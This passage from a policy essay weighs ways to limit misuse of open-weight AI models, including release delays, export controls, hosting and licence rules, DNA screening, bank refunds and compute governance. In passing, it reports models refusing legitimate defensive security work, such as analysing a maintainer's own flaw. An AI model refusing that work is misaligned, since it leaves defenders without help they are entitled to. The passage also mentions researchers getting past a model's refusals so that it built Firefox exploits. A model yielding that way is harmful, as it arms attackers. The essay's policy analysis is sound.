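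Despite the delay, Anthropic's researchers later got past the model's refusals with simple techniques, and the model built working attacks on new versions of Firefox in September and October. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. That depends largely on how many flaws the partners found and how many users installed the fixes in time, and Z.ai's total of 2,400 also covers its earlier models.

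Z.ai's two-week restriction was also very short compared with the nine months OpenAI took in 2019 to release all of GPT-2, a far weaker model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for hacking. A company can't enforce such a requirement after publishing a model's weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after release.

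Even so, the delay showed that a Chinese developer was willing to hold back a model for safety reasons. A longer delay might be worthwhile if the developer used it to fix a known list of vulnerable software. It would do little against fraud, where there is nothing comparable to fix.

### Export controls on open weights

Governments could also restrict the export of model weights. A US regulation of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it left out open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted. US export law generally doesn't cover software that anyone can already download, so a control on weights has to take effect before publication.

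In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. The article begins with an order about two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

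The order was disruptive, but it took effect immediately because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped further official downloads, but existing copies would have kept running. A government can therefore still act through chips, unpublished weights and hosted access, but these controls don't affect copies already on people's laptops.

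Requiring a license to publish models would affect many people who have done nothing wrong. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to identify everyone who downloads them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, but programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, and they can learn almost nothing from reading billions of weights.

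### Download sites, licences and app stores

Most people get their models from a few websites. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or decline to host versions designed never to refuse a request. These measures take few resources and probably deter casual users who would not know where else to look.

Limiting who can download a model's weights works badly against determined users because the files are easy to copy. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's requests to remove the copies didn't stop them from spreading. Many early users of llama.cpp ran those leaked files.

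Restrictions on one site can also push models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported two months later that users had uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find for people who used only Civitai.

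Licences mainly influence companies with something to lose. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence allows nearly everyone to use and modify the model. Only a business that offers access to the model as a service and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai. This could affect a few giant cloud companies, but someone running the model at home faces no comparable requirement. A stricter licence could forbid fraud, but fraud is already illegal, and to enforce the ban the developer would have to find out who was committing it.

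App stores have more power over phones than over computers. Apple could reject any iPhone app that runs uncensored models, and most users would have no easy alternative. Android normally lets people install apps from elsewhere, and laptops run almost any program the owner downloads. Phones can run only the smallest models, so the stores mainly control access to less capable ones.

### Controls on the harmful act

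A person who has obtained a harmful answer still has to act on it to cause harm. Controls at this stage work wherever the model ran, and they also work against people who used no model.

#### DNA orders

Making most dangerous viruses from scratch requires synthetic DNA. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a good reason for ordering it. Members of the industry's main screening group represent about 80% of the market, but screening has long been voluntary in most countries. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, divide an order among several companies or buy a machine that makes DNA.

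AI can also help people disguise a sequence. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that screening software missed many toxin genes that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned genes most likely to produce working toxins. Mandatory screening would add some expense and delay for DNA companies and their customers, but it would not require anyone to inspect home computers.

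#### Software updates

Faster updates protect against attackers whether they use local models, hosted models or no model at all, but they can't help devices whose makers no longer supply fixes. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for most connected products, normally for at least five years. The requirement will make products more expensive to support and won't help with equipment already in use.

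#### Payments and accounts

Fraudsters can write messages for almost nothing, but they still have to receive the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost, so both have a reason to delay suspicious payments and look for criminals' accounts. Banks sometimes block honest customers, though, and fraudsters can ask for cryptocurrency instead.

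Social networks can make propaganda more expensive by checking new accounts and removing groups of accounts that act together. They can do this without knowing which model wrote the text, because they have records of when each account was created, which devices it was used on and what was posted from it. Stricter identity checks would catch more fake accounts, but they would also expose dissidents and other people who need to stay anonymous.

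#### Criminal law

Fraud, extortion and hacking are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. Some newer laws deal specifically with AI. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including fake ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A British bill introduced in February 2025 went further, proposing to ban possession of AI models designed to produce sexual images of children. Under such a law, a file on a private computer can itself be evidence of a crime, though the police still need a reason to search the computer.

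Civil liability gives companies another reason to be careful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the EU's revised product liability law, under which businesses that use modified models in their products may have to pay for damage. It adds that liability rules do little about non-commercial misuse. A scammer in another country may be hard to identify and harder to sue or arrest.

Fraud and propaganda, Puri's strongest examples of home misuse, are also the ones that depend most on banks and social networks. Controls on the act are therefore the most promising response to them. These controls work least well against harassment, which can do harm before anyone removes it, and against attacks on equipment that nobody updates.

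### Restricting the most capable releases

People who favour limits on release argue that publishing weights is irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this point while rejecting a simple choice between open and closed models. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it is too late to do much about that model.

Amodei's best argument is that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving everyone the same model would not benefit defenders equally. In June 2026, he argued that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

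Amodei opposes a ban on all open models. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, since the people responsible are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would also protect companies such as Anthropic from competition. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea too, but says there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

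The obvious objection is that one country can't enforce such a limit alone. Just Security has also published the argument that shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. China has not settled its policy. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". China could therefore restrict releases later, but other governments can't count on it.

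### Keeping weights open and building defences

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Google and OpenAI signed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who use open models, and Anthropic benefits from selling a closed one, but these commercial interests don't settle the argument.

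The best argument for openness is that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help. KIberblick describes a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own program. An attacker can try to get round a refusal or switch models, while a company's security team may have to follow the provider's rules.

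Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open-weight models, because the rest of the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. That could improve the models most people use by default, but it would not stop someone who wants an unsafe model from choosing a different one.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread, and dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims. It also recommends that policymakers pay more attention to companies that provide access to models. That would help with hosted models, but local inference involves no such company.

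The argument for openness is stronger for software that updates automatically than for biology. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and he wants to settle the question by testing each model.

### Whether restriction only moves the risk

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative pushes people towards options that nobody monitors. They may use unofficial copies, rely more on foreign cloud companies or choose providers outside Western law. Poorer countries would lose the most. The paper cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics processors needed for AI. For many other countries, downloading a small model is the most realistic way to have one they control.

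The paper's evidence that restrictions lead to evasion is mostly indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of data-centre chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 security managers, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples concern chip controls and company rules, and neither measures what happens when a government restricts downloadable models.

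Moving a risk can also reduce it, because some people give up when a model becomes harder to find and others have to use a weaker one. For example, chips cost more on the black market, and prosecutors eventually found the smuggling network. Model files are much easier to smuggle than chips, so restricting a file that has already spread probably displaces more of the risk. Restriction should work better on a model that nobody has released yet.

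The paper favours open weights with controls in the chips, but it predicts that a restriction would drive away fewer people if it came with subsidised access to monitored cloud machines. This access would attract researchers and businesses who need a good model and don't mind supervision. People who choose local models for privacy would have less reason to accept it, and people trying to avoid oversight would have no reason to.

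### Limiting compute governance to training and large-scale use

Another position is that governments can't supervise home computers through compute governance and should use it where computing power is still concentrated. Sastry and colleagues come close to this when they advise governments to leave consumer hardware alone. A government can then focus on a limited number of large data centres, without inspecting millions of private machines.

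Slower progress in the largest models would eventually slow local models too, because local models learn much of what they can do from larger ones. Amodei makes a similar argument for chip controls, which would hamper the training of powerful models beyond the reach of American law, including some that their developers would otherwise release. Limits on large-scale use would also make it harder to run thousands of agents at once.

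This approach does nothing about the capable models already on people's computers, and developers keep finding ways to improve models without much larger training runs, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A government that takes this approach therefore needs banks, software makers and DNA suppliers to deal with the misuse that is possible with a single machine.
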